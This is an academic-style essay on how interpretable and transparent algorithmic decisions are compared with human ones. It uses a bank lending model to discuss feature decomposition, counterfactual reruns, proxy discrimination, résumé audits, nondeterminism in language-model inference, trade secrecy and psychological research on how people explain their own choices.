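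They also concede that the best explanation for someone depends on her existing concepts, the kinds of explanation she finds easy to follow, and her aims. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more detail than someone who only wants to nudge its behaviour. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Methods that seem neutral also have built-in assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that activations are sums of them.

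### One structure or many descriptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Their main example is feature splitting. Depending on the settings researchers choose, a sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones, and there is no principled way to decide which set is right. At the bank, one autoencoder might find a single feature for unreliable income and a larger one separate features for commission, seasonal work and gaps in employment.

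Researchers who expect one true set of features see this as a defect in the method. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where a neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Neither level is more real. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

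Someone who believes a model has a definite structure can accept most of this. Commission is one kind of unreliable income, so the broad feature and the narrow ones could both be real, just as neurons and channels are. Williams and colleagues therefore have a strong case against a single privileged level of description, but variety across levels doesn't imply that descriptions at the same level can conflict. The evidence for conflict comes from the XOR network.

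The purpose of an explanation also affects how precisely researchers need to identify the structure. Joshi and colleagues point out that sorting cases into two groups requires only a description of the activations in which a straight boundary separates the groups, even if each feature in it mixes several concepts. Correcting one fact stored in a model without disturbing others requires isolating the individual element that holds it, so an explanation that is adequate for sorting can be useless for this task.

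But past success isn't enough to make an explanation adequate. Joshi and colleagues criticise the proposal to judge interpretability methods only by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. They cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail on inputs that differ from those used to develop them. If the bank's analysts find a feature that predicts refusals among salaried applicants, they can't tell from that success whether it will also work for the self-employed. To judge that, they need some reason to think the feature reflects how the model decides.

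Full access settles questions that specify an input, a change and an output. For example, the analysts can find out what the model would have output for B with a particular unit set to zero by running it that way, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone divides the network into features. The question "How does the model decide?" doesn't specify the level of detail, the range of applicants or the standard for a correct answer. The analysts have to choose all three, and the XOR result suggests that several answers may remain even then.

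A manager who wants an alert whenever income plays a large part in a refusal may need only the broad feature for unreliable income. An engineer who wants the model to stop penalising commission but still consider gaps in employment needs the narrow features.

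## The case that algorithms are more transparent because they can be rerun and inspected

An investigator who suspects the bank of discriminating against women may not need to identify any features or circuits in its model. If she changes "woman" to "man" on a refused application, runs the model again and gets an approval, she already has strong evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues build on this kind of test to argue that algorithms can be more transparent than people. Their argument runs as follows:

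1. Investigators can run an algorithm again with one fact about the applicant changed.
2. They can also examine its training data and the objective its builders gave it, if the law makes organisations keep these records.
3. They can do neither with a human decision-maker.
4. Discrimination is therefore easier to prove when an algorithm is involved.

Kleinberg and colleagues concede at the start that "one cannot determine what an algorithm will do by reading the underlying code", and they call this a mathematical impossibility. The mathematical result is that no method can work out the behaviour of every possible program from its code. Some programs, such as the loan rule, are still easy to read. The argument for transparency doesn't depend on reading the code, so it applies to both the loan rule and a network with a billion weights.

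The claim is also limited to proving discrimination, which American law divides into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, even if the reason is an accurate statistic, such as women leaving a certain job sooner on average. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, such as a running test for security guards who never need to run.

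A court needs answers to specific questions, such as whether a rejected woman would have got the job if she had been a man, or whether another rule would have served the firm as well with a smaller gap between the groups. An algorithm can be transparent on these questions even if nobody understands how it works inside, so transparency, like interpretability, can depend on the question asked.

### Tracing a gap between groups

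Changing one fact about an applicant, such as sex, and rerunning the screener, the finished model that scores applicants, can establish that sex affected the score. It can't establish why the screener uses sex, because that depends on the trainer, the procedure that produced the screener from past data.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener follows mechanically from three choices by its builders: the outcome to predict, the inputs to use and the training procedure, including the training data. Any gap between two groups' scores must come from these choices or from existing differences between the groups, such as worse schools for one of them.

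They express this as an equation. For any quantity v, let D(v) be its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Let f be applicants' true productivity, g the outcome that the builders chose to measure, h the ideal prediction of that outcome from the chosen inputs, and t the score that the finished screener gives. Then:

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

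Everything on the right except D(t) cancels out, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. One of their examples is a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work, which may put women at a disadvantage if they have more to do at home. Suppose we put every quantity on the same 100-point scale and find these gaps between men and women:

| Quantity | Gap | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|
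| True productivity (f) | 2 | 2 points from conditions outside the process |
| Hours at work (g) | 6 | 4 points from the choice of outcome |
| Ideal prediction of hours from the firm's inputs (h) | 9 | 3 points from the choice of inputs |
| Finished screener's score (t) | 10 | 1 point from the training procedure |

An investigator with the firm's files can test the training procedure by training her own screener on the same data. If hers predicts the outcome much better, the firm either built its screener poorly or interfered with the result. She can also run the firm's training procedure on artificial data in which Black applicants are more productive than white applicants. If the resulting screener still ranks white applicants higher, something in the procedure is probably biased.

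The training data need a separate check. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while, so that an algorithm trained on its records will learn to reject minority applicants. Training a second screener on those records would reproduce the bias. An investigator would have to compare the people in the records with everyone who applied to discover it.

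The split between outside conditions and the choice of outcome is harder to establish, because nobody has a record of true productivity. Someone who measures productivity by hours at work would put the first gap at 6 and conclude that the choice of outcome added nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that good performance is hard to define even for a cashier, who might be punctual, keep accurate accounts or bring customers back. So the firm's files show which outcome it chose, but people still have to judge whether that choice was reasonable.

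Even so, this is more than they could learn from a manager who says she hires "good workers". They may also be able to compare the firm's choice with its other documents. If the firm says it trained the algorithm on attendance because it values attendance most, years of performance reviews that hardly mention attendance would be evidence against that claim.

Running the trainer with different choices can also show what would have to be given up to reduce a gap. Kleinberg and colleagues used records of American students to simulate college admissions, holding the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of the class when the algorithm ignored race and 19% when it used race to predict grades. An admissions committee could hardly say how its own choices would have changed if it had treated race differently.

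### When changing one entry reveals nothing

A screener can discriminate without using the protected characteristic. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) gives the example of a bank that may not refuse loans because of marital status. Its model instead uses two facts that tend to go with divorce, a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. In Fagan's invented data, these facts predict defaults perfectly but contribute nothing once a statistician adds marital status to the model. They are proxies because they predicted defaults only through their connection with marital status.

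If an investigator changed an applicant's marital status and reran the bank's model, the decision would stay the same, because the model never receives that information. If she changed the applicant's last name, the decision might change, but she still wouldn't know why last names matter. To find out, she would have to train a new model on data that includes past borrowers' marital status, which the bank may never have recorded.

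Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that an algorithm without access to race or sex can still use proxies for them. Rerunning the algorithm, as in their first premise, is therefore a good test for direct use of a characteristic such as race or sex, but investigators need the training data to look for proxies. Fagan thinks that the people bringing a case are best placed to search for less discriminatory models, if they can get the data. Whether a bank may legally use a proxy can depend on whether the proxy serves a legitimate business need that the bank could not meet in a less discriminatory way.

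When a language model reads applications as text, even changing "woman" to "man" is ambiguous, because the application may also contain a first name, a period of maternity leave and membership of a women's sports club. The investigator could change only that word or all of these details, and the two tests might give different results. She has to decide whether she wants to know the effect of the word or of everything that suggests the applicant is a woman.

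### Audits of human decisions

A manager who is given the same application twice, with a different name the second time, can't be expected to have forgotten the first. Researchers can run a similar test on many managers at once. In a résumé audit, they send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and count how many applicants in each group the employers call back.

In a classic audit published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago four résumés for each job opening, two with white-sounding names and two with African American-sounding names. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, who include Mullainathan, the résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which analyses the same experiment, puts the difference at 3.1 percentage points. Together, these figures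 imply callback rates of roughly 9% for white-sounding names and 6% for African American-sounding names.

Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) report a much larger audit in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*. In 2016 and 2017, they sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements by 4,969 firms across the United States. In management jobs, employers called back Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men 18 to 28% less often than otherwise identical white men. The callback gap between Black and white men was 5.1 percentage points in management but only 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs.

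Braun and colleagues also assigned qualifications at random. In jobs where employers rely less on subjective judgement, an internship in sales narrowed the gaps by 4.1 percentage points, and programming and data-analysis skills narrowed them by 3.7 points. In jobs that leave more to judgement, the same qualifications did not narrow the gaps. Researchers can therefore use audits to estimate how some changes to an application would have affected the outcome, but only on average across many employers.

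An average difference in callback rates is weak evidence about why any single applicant was refused. Suppose 100 employers each receive one application from a white applicant and one from a Black applicant. Six call both, three call only the white applicant and 91 call neither, which matches the audit's callback rates of 9% and 6%. The Black applicant hears nothing from 94 employers, and only three of them would have called if the name had sounded white. The chance that the name made the difference in a randomly chosen refusal is therefore about 3%. The audit is good evidence of discrimination in this market, but it doesn't identify the three employers.

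Sending several applications to each opening helps only a little. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and calls only the two with white-sounding names. An employer who chose two of the four at random would make the same choice one time in six. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) grades large American companies, using an experiment that sampled 125 entry-level vacancies from each. That is enough to compare companies, but the vacancies were at different establishments, so a company's grade doesn't explain one manager's decision.

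This limitation matters in court. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that death sentences were more common when the defendant was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not proved discrimination in his own case.

A firm's hiring records often can't supply a comparison between two people who differ only in sex or race either. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a firm that has hired ten people for a job in five years, when twenty qualifications might be relevant. Ten people are too few to find such a pair. If an algorithm had made the decisions, an investigator could create the comparison by changing the sex or race on an application and rerunning the algorithm.

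The third premise therefore seems right for managers who use their own judgement, but it is weaker for people who follow a written rule. If clerks apply the five-question loan rule by hand, an investigator can apply the rule herself to any altered application and compare the clerks' decisions with the results. A written rule makes this test possible whether or not it runs on a computer. Braun and colleagues also find smaller gaps between groups where employers can rely more on verifiable criteria. Some of the advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to algorithms therefore comes from using explicit rules instead of discretion.

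### Why language models give different answers

The loan rule always gives the same form the same score, but a language model may respond differently to the same input, which makes the first premise harder to apply.

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software that turns a language model's probabilities into text often chooses each fragment at random, in proportion to its probability. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that these choices come from a pseudo-random number generator. Someone who saves the generator's state can therefore repeat a run exactly if the model, input, method of choosing and computing environment also stay the same.

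The bank's engineers could instead set the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, to zero. The software should then always choose the most probable fragment. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same input can still produce different text, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. When two fragments have almost the same score, a rounding difference like this can change which one the software chooses.

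The order of the additions can change because providers process many users' requests together in batches. In September 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main reason that language model services give inconsistent answers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes their conclusion that batch size varies with the number of requests on a server. The bank's model could therefore approve or reject a borderline applicant depending on how many other people were using the same server.

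Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the calculations independent of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a system that does so, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such systems can produce identical outputs in repeated runs. A bank could use one if it runs its own model, but if it rents a model from a provider, it usually can't control how the provider groups its requests.

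*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences had a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. So a single rerun is least reliable for borderline applicants, for whom a small change to the application is also most likely to matter.

### From one rerun to many

Suppose the bank's model approves a woman's application 45% of the time. An investigator runs it once and gets a refusal, then changes "woman" to "man" and gets an approval. Even if sex makes no difference, this will happen in about a quarter of such tests (0.55 × 0.45).

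She can solve this problem by running each version 200 times. If the model approves 45% of the women's versions and 60% of the men's, the difference is about three times its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance). This is still a much better test than anyone could run on a manager.

But the investigator has learned only that being a man raises the chance of approval, and the woman wants to know whether she would have got the loan if she had been a man. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves the application if the number is below the model's probability of approval. If the number was 0.5, the bank refused her but would have approved a man. If it was 0.7, the bank would have refused either of them.

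If the bank saved the number, the woman can find out for certain whether her sex made the difference. Otherwise, she knows only that the number was above 0.45, because the bank refused her. Numbers between 0.45 and 0.60 make up 27% of that range (0.15 ÷ 0.55), so there is a 27% chance that her sex made the difference. A résumé audit also gives only a probability, but this one is about one model and one application instead of a whole labour market.

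### Updates and agents

The investigator may also be unable to run the same model. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that providers can replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier that helps them notice changes in its system. The investigator can use the identifier to help detect changes since the bank refused an applicant, but she can't run the earlier version unless someone has kept it.

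AI agents add another difficulty because they collect information as they work. Hydari and Iqbal describe a repeating cycle in which the model produces text, software turns the text into an action such as a database search, and the result becomes part of the next input. A small difference in the text can lead to a different search, different information and a different decision. The same search can also return different results the next day because a web page or database has changed, which saving the random number generator's state can't prevent.

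Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording what the agent's tools return, so that people can replay a run with the same information. This works well for repeating the original decision, but less well for finding out what the agent would have done if an input had been different. Suppose the bank's agent saw that an applicant's income was unstable and looked up her employer. If an investigator changes the income to "stable", the agent may check her tax records instead. The bank has no recording of that search because the agent didn't make it in the original run. The investigator can run the search now, but the records may have changed, so the result may differ from what the agent would have found at the time.

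### What the trainer reveals about a rented model

The second premise also fits some models better than others. A bank that trains a model on its own repayment records has to specify what the model should predict, but it doesn't have to do this when it rents a general-purpose language model and instructs it to "approve reliable applicants". That instruction is about as vague as a manager's statement that she hires good workers. The training objective doesn't reveal what the model treats as reliable either, because the developer trained the model mainly on other tasks, such as predicting text.

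An investigator could still change applications and observe the results. But she couldn't divide a gap between men and women into the parts due to the outcome, the inputs and the training procedure, because the bank never chose an outcome for training. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their framework to cases where the trainer, the screener and the training data are all fixed, stored objects. For the bank, a rented language model may meet none of these conditions.

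### Missing records

Even an organisation that builds its own algorithms may not keep the files needed to rerun or inspect them. Kleinberg and colleagues mention internet search and online advertising, where new data arrive constantly and the training algorithm keeps producing new screening algorithms. By the time someone complains about a decision, the version that made it may no longer exist.

They suggest that new laws could require firms to store more, and compare this with the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. American law then required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract. This shows that governments sometimes impose very large record-keeping duties, but not whether the benefits would justify the cost in any particular industry.

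### Secrecy

A firm may have complete records and refuse to share them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an algorithm to screen job applications and found in its own tests that it disadvantaged women. For Kleinberg and colleagues, a case like this illustrates how an algorithm can reveal the biases in past human decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) uses the same case to illustrate how opaque systems can hide bias. Both readings are reasonable, since Amazon could test the algorithm but rejected applicants could not.

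Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies, and to varying degrees private firms, act as agents of the public when they make important decisions about people. This creates a principal-agent problem, because the agents also have interests of their own. They may say they need secrecy to protect the public when they really want to conceal a bad model. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think that courts and regulators should not leave decisions about disclosure to these agents.

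A common reason for keeping a model secret is that applicants would otherwise game it by making themselves look more eligible than they are. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The model must use imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about, applicants must be able to change them, the change must take little money or effort, and it must leave applicants no more deserving than before.

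The loan rule shows how narrow the risk of gaming can be. An applicant might borrow money from a friend for a day to answer "yes" to the question about savings, which would meet all four conditions. But an applicant can't undo a past default. Someone who moves from commission to a steady salary may really become more likely to repay, so that change isn't gaming. The bank might have a reason to conceal exactly how it checks savings, but the risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding the whole rule.

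Firms also claim that their models are trade secrets. The usual argument is that without secrecy, competitors could copy an invention before its creator recovered the cost of developing it. Cofone and Strandburg think this rarely justifies secrecy when a government builds its own system, because the public has already paid for it. The same is true when a government orders a custom system, since the price can cover the cost of development.

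Secrecy is easier to justify for a private lender in a competitive market. But trade secrecy normally has practical limits, because competitors may take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this may be almost impossible for outsiders when one organisation uses a system privately, so the secret can last much longer than the investment justifies. This won't be true of every lender. Zhong and colleagues worry that competitors could reconstruct a simple lending model from a few queries.

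### Error rates as a reason to look further

Cofone and Strandburg recommend first disclosing how often a model makes each kind of mistake, and for whom, which reveals little about how the model works. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 30% of reliable applicants in one group and 10% in another. Under their proposal, this difference would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the bank would have to explain the difference to avoid disclosing more. The error rates alone would not prove illegal discrimination.

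This is a sensible way to decide which secrets deserve investigation, but lenders would have trouble calculating one of the rates because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and it affects training as well as error rates. A lender could estimate how many reliable applicants it refuses by approving a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, but it would lose money whenever one of them defaulted.

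Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a bank has options between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. It could publish its error rates, tell applicants which facts counted against them, and give a regulator confidential access to the model and the training data. Competitors would learn little, while the regulator could rerun the model on altered applications.

### When the argument holds

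The argument is strongest when a stored model makes the decision and an independent investigator has a legal right to use it. What else she needs depends on her question:

| Question | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Would this applicant have got the loan if the form had said "man"? | The version of the model that made the decision, the application, and any random numbers or outside information it used |
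| Does the model favour men in general? | The model and a realistic set of applications to run many times |
| Is the model using a proxy for marital status? | The training data, the marital status of past borrowers and a way to train a new model |
| Did the choice of outcome put women at a disadvantage? | A record of the choice, data on other possible outcomes and a view about which outcome matters |
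| Why did a loan officer overrule the model? | The officer's own account, or evidence about her other decisions |

Nobody can rerun the loan officer's decision, because a human made it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that good records would at least show when an officer had overruled the model. An investigator can explain most refusals by rerunning the model if officers rarely overrule it. If they often do, the bank may be unable to explain many of its decisions, even with a fully recorded algorithm.

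## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard of explanation

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan applicant, but a loan officer overrules it and refuses him. Nobody can rerun her decision, but the applicant can ask for her reasons, and she might say that his business is too new. Most people would accept that as an explanation. If the model had refused him, many of the same people would want to know how the model works. Whether this difference is justified depends partly on how much her reasons reveal about her decision.

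### The case for a single standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argue that holding people and machines to different standards is usually unjustified. They distinguish a person's reasons from the process that led to her decision. Decisions about credit and parole often depend on hunches and first impressions that the decision-maker can't describe, and people sometimes invent a plausible explanation afterwards without realising it. Even a judge who states how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing can't say how her brain arrived at those weights.

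Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances" to describe what people do offer when they give reasons. Each stance is a level at which someone can explain and predict what a thing does.

People who take the physical stance explain behaviour by physics and chemistry. An engineer might describe the electric charges that move through the bank's computer as it scores an application.

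From the design stance, people explain how the parts work together. The engineer might say that the program adds up the points and compares the total with 5.

People who take the intentional stance toward something treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays home on Saturday night because she believes she spent too much last week and wants to save for a house. Her friends can understand this without knowing anything about her neurons, and a description of billions of neurons wouldn't help them.

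As far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has required a judge or an official to explain a decision from the design stance. They think that since we accept intentional explanations from people, we should accept similar ones from machines. As an example of a double standard, they cite a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee wanted regulators in fields such as medicine and finance to be able to insist on more transparent AI even if it was less accurate, although nobody asks doctors to become less accurate so that others can inspect how they think.

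Zerilli and colleagues recommend explaining a machine's decision by how much each factor counted, or by what would have had to be different. A driver might learn that driving at night raised her insurance premium, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night. The bank could tell B that an unstable income and a past default counted against the application, and that a "yes" on either question would have been enough.

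Explanations like these don't really depend on treating the machine as an agent. The statement about driving at night answers a counterfactual question, and it is true or false whether or not the insurer's software has anything like beliefs. A human insurer could tell a customer the same thing, but neither of them could check it by rerunning the insurer's mind. Machines can therefore sometimes be better than people at giving the explanations that Zerilli and colleagues prefer. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms are potentially more transparent than people, but Kleinberg and colleagues have since argued this.

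Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. They consider several reasons to be stricter with machines. One is that a single algorithm may decide about millions of people, but so may a supreme court, and both should then meet a high standard. Another is that committees may reduce human bias, but psychologists have found that prejudicial news coverage affects juries about as much as judges.

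Another possible objection is that nobody can punish an algorithm. They answer that punishment exists because people have motives that lead them astray, and machines don't. This answer is weaker than the others because the people who build and use the machine have such motives. For example, a bank may save money by using a poor model and prefer not to explain its mistakes.

They accept one exception. If algorithms became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators would probably be justified in holding them to a stricter standard to get the best out of them.

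### How well people know their own reasons

The loan officer's answer gives the applicant something to dispute. He can argue that a new business isn't a good reason to refuse a loan, or show her that his business is ten years old. But he may still not know what led her to refuse him. Psychologists have tested how often people can identify what led to their own decisions.

The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 people compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to prefer those further to the right. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people chose each pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain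 their own behaviour as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

This method has the same limitation as a résumé audit. If position made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen the pair on the far right, but about 21 did. Position must have influenced some of them, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

Critics have also questioned whether people were wrong to deny the effect. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever it seemed at least as good as the one before. In that case, position affected only the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said she had compared the stockings and preferred the last pair would have described her decision correctly. A shopper who said her pair was better made would still have been wrong, because the pairs were identical.

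Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested individual reports more directly in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

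Researchers call this choice blindness. It shows that people can sincerely give reasons they didn't have when they chose, but not that their reasons are false when nobody has swapped the photographs. People also care much less about a quick choice between two strangers' faces than about a decision on a loan or a prison sentence, which they may think through and write down.

These experiments support the claim that the reasons people give for a decision can fail to reveal what led to it, but they don't show how often this happens in courts and banks. They also don't directly support lower standards for machines, since the same findings could be used to argue for more checks on loan officers.

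### How well people think they understand human experts

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people demand more of machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. *Decisions Made by Human Experts Can Be as Inscrutable as Those Made by Algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that support this suspicion.

Participants read about either a human expert or an algorithm that had to judge whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed a disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. They then rated how well they understood the way the expert or algorithm would decide. In all three cases, people felt they understood the human better.

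Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach its decision. Trying to explain something often makes people more realistic about how well they understand it. Their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, but further for the human expert, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume that experts make decisions the way they would themselves. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk of reoffending. This raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the human expert, but not the algorithm. In another, participants were asked to think about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. This lowered their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist, but not the algorithm.

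The experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how much anyone could find out about it, so they can't establish that experts and algorithms are equally opaque. They explain why people might apply a double standard, but the stricter standard for algorithms could be right even if people hold it for a bad reason. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that strict demands on algorithms could harm society when the algorithms are more accurate than the people they replace. Young replies that clear evidence of this accuracy in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to persuade the public.

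### The Boeing 737 MAX

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that intentional explanations are sometimes not enough. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed near Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people. *The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters* (Blog of the APA, 2019) adds that a second crash, near Addis Ababa in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346, and that flight recorder data pointed partly to surprisingly simple design errors.

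The aircraft had an automatic system that adjusted its angle in flight. The system relied heavily on a single sensor, which malfunctioned on the Jakarta flight and sent a false reading. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This explanation is coherent, but engineers can't use it to prevent another crash. They need to know that one faulty sensor was enough to make the system push the nose down, and the intentional stance leaves out such details.

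Zerilli and colleagues could try to add the sensor to an intentional explanation, just as we would mention broken instruments when explaining the false belief that led a pilot to dive. But this would still not explain why the system had no protection against a bad reading. That question is about the people who designed it, so an investigator would ask Boeing's engineers and managers for their reasons. A full account of the crash needs both a design explanation of the machine and intentional explanations of its makers.

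Günther and Kasirzadeh build a general argument on the example. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they think people should make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can. But engineers can often explain the design of an algorithm, whereas scientists know too little about the brain to explain most human decisions in this way. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should, by default, expect more transparency from algorithms than from people.

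Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that design explanations can matter for people too. Some patients with a neurological disorder swear at others involuntarily, and explaining this by a desire to insult would be misleading. But such explanations are available more often for algorithms than for people. They add that people can redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does.

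This is a good argument for making design explanations available to investigators, but not for giving one to everyone. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a good explanation in conversation includes only what is necessary and relevant, and a refused applicant would learn very little from a wiring diagram. The crash investigator asks what to change in the system, while the applicant asks what counted against him. Once we separate these questions, the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

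### Networks without describable beliefs

The Boeing system had a "belief" that people could put into words. Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about networks that have no such "belief". They call these networks proper black boxes.

They imagine a network that looks at 1,200 pixels and decides whether a picture contains a dog. One of the quantities it calculates from the colours of the first few pixels might be:

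x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Suppose this quantity often determines the network's answer. Nobody knows how to express it as a belief, such as the belief that dogs have four legs. We could truthfully say that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change might make no difference in another picture. Dennett allows intentional explanations only where they help people predict what a system will do, so this explanation fails his test.

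A second model might give an approximate explanation of the original quantity in ordinary words, but Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody can check whether the approximation is faithful if nobody knows what the quantity means. They conclude that people have to fall back on design explanations for such networks, at least until better methods exist.

The argument works best for inputs such as pixels, which mean little one at a time. A network that scores loan applications may calculate internal quantities that are just as strange, but its inputs are facts such as income and savings. The bank can still tell an applicant that a stable income would have changed the result, and it can check this by running the network again with that change.

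It is also unclear how much a design explanation would help with the dog. Someone could read the formula above and still not know why the network mistook a sofa for a spaniel. Günther and Kasirzadeh have shown that an intentional explanation may be unavailable, but a design explanation that nobody can understand is a poor replacement.

### Reasons as commitments

The reasons a person gives can also affect what she does next. If the loan officer says she refuses businesses less than two years old, her colleagues will expect her to refuse the next one too. If she approves it, they may accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she has to act on the reason she gave, even if it had little to do with her original decision.

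On the view philosophers call "mindshaping", people who state their beliefs or reasons are partly describing their minds and partly committing themselves to think and act accordingly. A statement can then become accurate because the person who made it lives up to it.

Later research on choice blindness fits this view. When researchers asked participants to choose between the same faces again, those who had explained a swapped choice tended to pick the face they had been tricked into defending. In a similar experiment, people rated political statements and then received false feedback about their answers. Many accepted the changed answers, and the change could last at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

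Explaining a machine's output usually does not affect how the machine decides later cases. Suppose one program predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and a second program, built to explain the predictions, lists age as the decisive factor when the first actually used ethnicity. The explanations will keep being wrong in the same way until a programmer notices. A parole officer who cited age would be under at least some pressure to decide by age in future.

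This is an advantage of human reasons, but it depends on other people noticing inconsistencies. An officer who works alone and keeps no records may never be held to the reasons they give. Weakness of will can also stop an officer from acting on those reasons. The advantage concerns future decisions, so an applicant the officer has already refused still doesn't know why.

A bank can also commit to how its machine will decide. It could announce that it refuses loans to businesses less than two years old, build that rule into its software and let a regulator check it. The commitment would belong to the bank, and the regulator could enforce it more easily than a loan officer's colleagues can enforce a commitment she makes.

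Language models complicate the comparison because a model's output becomes part of its later input. A reason it gives early in a conversation can influence its later answers in that conversation. But the reason has no effect on the next applicant unless someone stores it and supplies it again.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people and machines may be equally transparent, in that both can offer plausible reasons after the event. He thinks machines should still meet a higher standard because their hidden processes are less stable, less uniform and less safe than people's.

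Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so people have long experience of how other people go wrong. Developers build AI systems quickly, from very different data and for different purposes. A system may therefore carry out its instructions in a way that no person would have considered. Hill also worries that such systems will discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways, whereas human racism is at least predictable.

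He denies defending a double standard, because he would hold people to the same standard if they resembled AI systems in these respects. In his view, we should be just as cautious about a new kind of human being with unfamiliar and possibly dangerous ways of thinking.

Hill is probably right that people can anticipate human mistakes more easily, but calling human judgement "safe" goes too far. The résumé audits found employers discriminating in a stable and predictable way, and the discrimination was still harmful. His argument also applies to some machines more than others. The five-question loan rule has no hidden process, while a large neural network trained on unfamiliar data may have the features that worry him. It seems better to base the standard on how well people know a system's weaknesses than on whether it is a machine.

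More reasons from the machine wouldn't address his concern either, because he thinks plausible reasons may hide the danger. Someone who wants to know whether a system will fail in an unexpected way has to test it or examine how it works.

### What language models write about their answers

When Zerilli and colleagues wrote, a separate program usually had to produce a machine's reasons, but a large language model can write its own. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and will also explain an answer afterwards if asked. These explanations read like a person's, so researchers have begun to test them in similar ways.

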